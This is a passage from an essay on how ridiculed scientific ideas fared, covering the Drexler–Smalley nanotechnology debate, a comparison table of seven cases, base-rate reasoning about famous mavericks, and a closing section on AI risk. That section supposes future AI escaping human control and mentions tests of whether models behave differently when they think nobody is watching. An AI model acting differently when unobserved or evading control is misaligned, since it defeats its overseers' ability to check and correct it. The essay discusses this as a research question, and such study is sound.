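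Few people worried about it until April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an alarming essay in *Wired*. The US government was starting a large programme to fund nanotechnology, which then mostly meant new materials and tiny electronic components. Researchers who depended on this money had a reason to separate their work from Drexler's. That would be protection of autonomy in Gieryn's terms, although many chemists sincerely thought assemblers were impossible.

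The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. In 2001 he argued that a machine could not control a chemical reaction atom by atom because its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens and too sticky to let go of what they were holding.

Drexler replied in an exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers, since his machines would bring reactive molecules together and let them bond. Cells already contain ribosomes, which build proteins from coded instructions, so molecular machines can clearly make things. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would work without water or enzymes. Smalley thought this ignored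 how complicated real chemistry is, and ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

Most of Smalley's case was criticism that Drexler could answer. The remark about children was an attempt to lower Drexler's standing and had no bearing on whether assemblers could work. In *Bounding an Emerging Technology* (2011), Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin analysed the exchange as boundary-work by both men. They argued that the magazine also took part by turning a set of interrelated, uncertain questions into a contest between two irreconcilable views. A chemist who thought some of Drexler's machines might work and others would not had no obvious side to take.

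Drexler soon gave up part of his warning. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. They thought an accident was very unlikely, because someone would have to design a runaway replicator deliberately, and that would be hard. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the phrase "grey goo". He still believed molecular manufacturing was possible and that people might use it to make weapons.

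Most scientists have set assemblers aside, but his central claim remains untested, whereas polywater failed when it was tested. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well such manufacturing would work, and recommended experiments. Chemists have since made simple molecular machines, including one in 2013 that joined a few amino acids in a set order, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or shown that one is impossible. Researchers may have avoided the subject because of its reputation, because Smalley had convinced them, or because the experiments were very hard.

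### What separated the two groups

| Idea | Decisive measurement | Independent replication | Mechanism | Evidence from another field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | For | Yes | Plausible decades before acceptance | For (geophysics) |
| Bacteria and ulcers | For | Yes | Incomplete | For (bacteriology) |
| Asteroid threat | For | Yes | Simple physics | For (geology) |
| Neural networks | For | Yes | Training method clear, theory incomplete | Little |
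| Polywater | Against | Yes, at first | Proposed, then withdrawn | Against (trace analysis) |
| Cold fusion | None in favour | Disputed | None accepted | Against (nuclear physics) |
| Assemblers | None | Nothing to replicate | Disputed | Mixed (biology for, chemistry against) |

Whether a decisive measurement supported the hypothesis best separates the two groups, but this is little help in advance, because such a measurement is usually the reason scientists accept an idea. A geologist in 1926 could not have consulted the seafloor magnetic stripes that settled the debate over continental drift in the 1960s.

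Independent replication can repeat the original error. Pethica's team confirmed polywater's properties because they followed Deryagin's recipe and so produced similar impurities. A second experiment is most useful when it removes a suspected source of error. The Austrian doctors did this for ulcers by testing antibiotics without bismuth, and Rousseau did it for polywater by analysing what was in the tubes. Evidence from another field is useful for the same reason. An error in Wegener's fossil evidence, for example, was unlikely to affect measurements of magnetism on the sea floor.

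A known mechanism was neither necessary nor sufficient for a hypothesis to be accepted. Geologists had a good mechanism for continental drift decades before they accepted it, while doctors adopted antibiotics for ulcers before anyone fully understood how bacteria cause them. Lippincott proposed an attractive mechanism for polywater, a honeycomb of water molecules, but polywater did not exist.

The change in results as experiments improved was more informative. In a 1953 talk on what he called "pathological science", the chemist Irving Langmuir observed that illusory effects tend to stay close to the limit of what instruments can detect. Polywater disappeared when chemists could analyse it properly, and the heat from cold fusion has remained sporadic, but the case for antibiotics grew stronger as the trials improved.

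Ridicule did not distinguish the two groups. People laughed at the asteroid threat, which was real, and at cold fusion, which probably was not. Proponents of the hypotheses that stayed rejected may even have had better credentials. Lippincott and Fleischmann were leaders in their specialties, while Marshall was a trainee and Wegener was a meteorologist among geologists. Confidence did not distinguish the groups either, since Deryagin defended polywater for years and Marshall was sure enough of his hypothesis to drink the bacteria.

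### Why the famous cases mislead

People who hold unpopular views often compare themselves with Wegener or Marshall. Suppose, for illustration, that one ridiculed idea in fifty is right, so that of 1,000 such ideas, 20 are right and 980 are wrong. Suppose too that 18 of the right ones become famous, because people like stories about neglected geniuses, but only 10 of the wrong ones do. Then 18 of the 28 famous ideas (64%) are right. Someone who had read all 28 stories might give the next ridiculed idea a 64% chance of being right, when its real chance is 2%.

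The same 28 stories could also come from a world in which ridiculed ideas are right far less often. If the 20 right ideas were among 10,000 ridiculed ones, and 10 of the wrong ones still became famous, the history books would look the same, but only one idea in 500 would be right. Reading about more famous cases can't tell us which of these worlds we live in.

Features such as evidence from another field can improve the odds. If 80% of right ideas had such evidence and only 4% of wrong ones did, then 16 right ideas and about 39 wrong ones out of the original 1,000 would pass. An idea that passed would have a 29% chance of being right, which is about fourteen times the earlier chance but still less than half. The 80% and 4% are also invented. Seven cases are too few to estimate the real percentages, especially since historians chose to write about these cases because they were interesting.

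Nobody knows how often ridiculed ideas turn out to be right, because there is no register of them and most probably ended in a rejected manuscript or a conversation. Successes and failures are also hard to classify. Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about what moves them, so he could count as a success, a failure or both. Verdicts can change as well, since a survey in 1950 would have listed continental drift among the failures. And if ridicule stops people from testing an idea, nobody learns whether it was right. Price, though sympathetic to mavericks, accepts that far more fringe proposals have failed than have later succeeded.

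### Where AI risk fits

The case for AI risk combines at least two claims, which have fared differently. One was that highly capable AI could be built soon. Many experts doubted this, and some laughed at it, but the claim has since passed hard tests. In 2025, for example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which forecasters three years earlier had thought very unlikely. Neural networks were vindicated in a similar way, after critics who had good reasons for doubt until the results came in. People who dismissed the danger only because they thought such AI was centuries away can no longer rely on that argument.

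The other claim is that such AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Success with the first claim does not establish this one, just as the growth of nanotechnology did not show that grey goo was likely. These systems do not exist yet, so the case for the danger, like Drexler's case for assemblers, relies heavily on reasoning about what a future machine would do. Researchers can test parts of that reasoning on current models, for example by checking whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. The results may not hold for much more capable models.

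Three of the seven historical ideas came with a warning of catastrophe. Astronomers were right about asteroids, Donahoe was wrong about polywater, and Drexler withdrew his warning about accidents. Three cases are too few to give a base rate, but they do show how people checked such warnings. Astronomers counted craters and asteroids. Sceptics of polywater could point out that the oceans had survived for billions of years. Neither method works for superintelligence, which has not existed before and so has no track record to examine.

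Waiting for decisive evidence was fairly safe in most of these cases. Geologists who waited for the magnetic stripes lost time, and people died because of the delay over ulcers, but scientists and doctors could still correct both mistakes. With AI, the decisive test might be the catastrophe itself. A decade without a catastrophe wouldn't prove the worriers wrong either, since a 10% risk comes to nothing nine times out of ten. Their warnings might also lead engineers to build safer systems that prevent a catastrophe, and the worriers may then look foolish because nothing went wrong.

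Price points out two differences between AI and the Challenger disaster. The engineers who warned about the shuttle's seals had designed the rockets that depended on them, whereas AI researchers are warning about a technology that is still some way from launch. NASA also had officials responsible for weighing the warning, though they failed, and he thought no institution yet had that responsibility for AI.

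AI also attracts far more money than cold fusion or assemblers. A bad reputation could keep those two subjects untested for decades because few people would pay for the experiments. Companies are spending vast sums to make AI more capable regardless of what anyone thinks of the warnings, so evidence about its abilities will keep arriving. Evidence about whether people can control AI depends more on someone choosing to look for it, which a bad reputation could still discourage.
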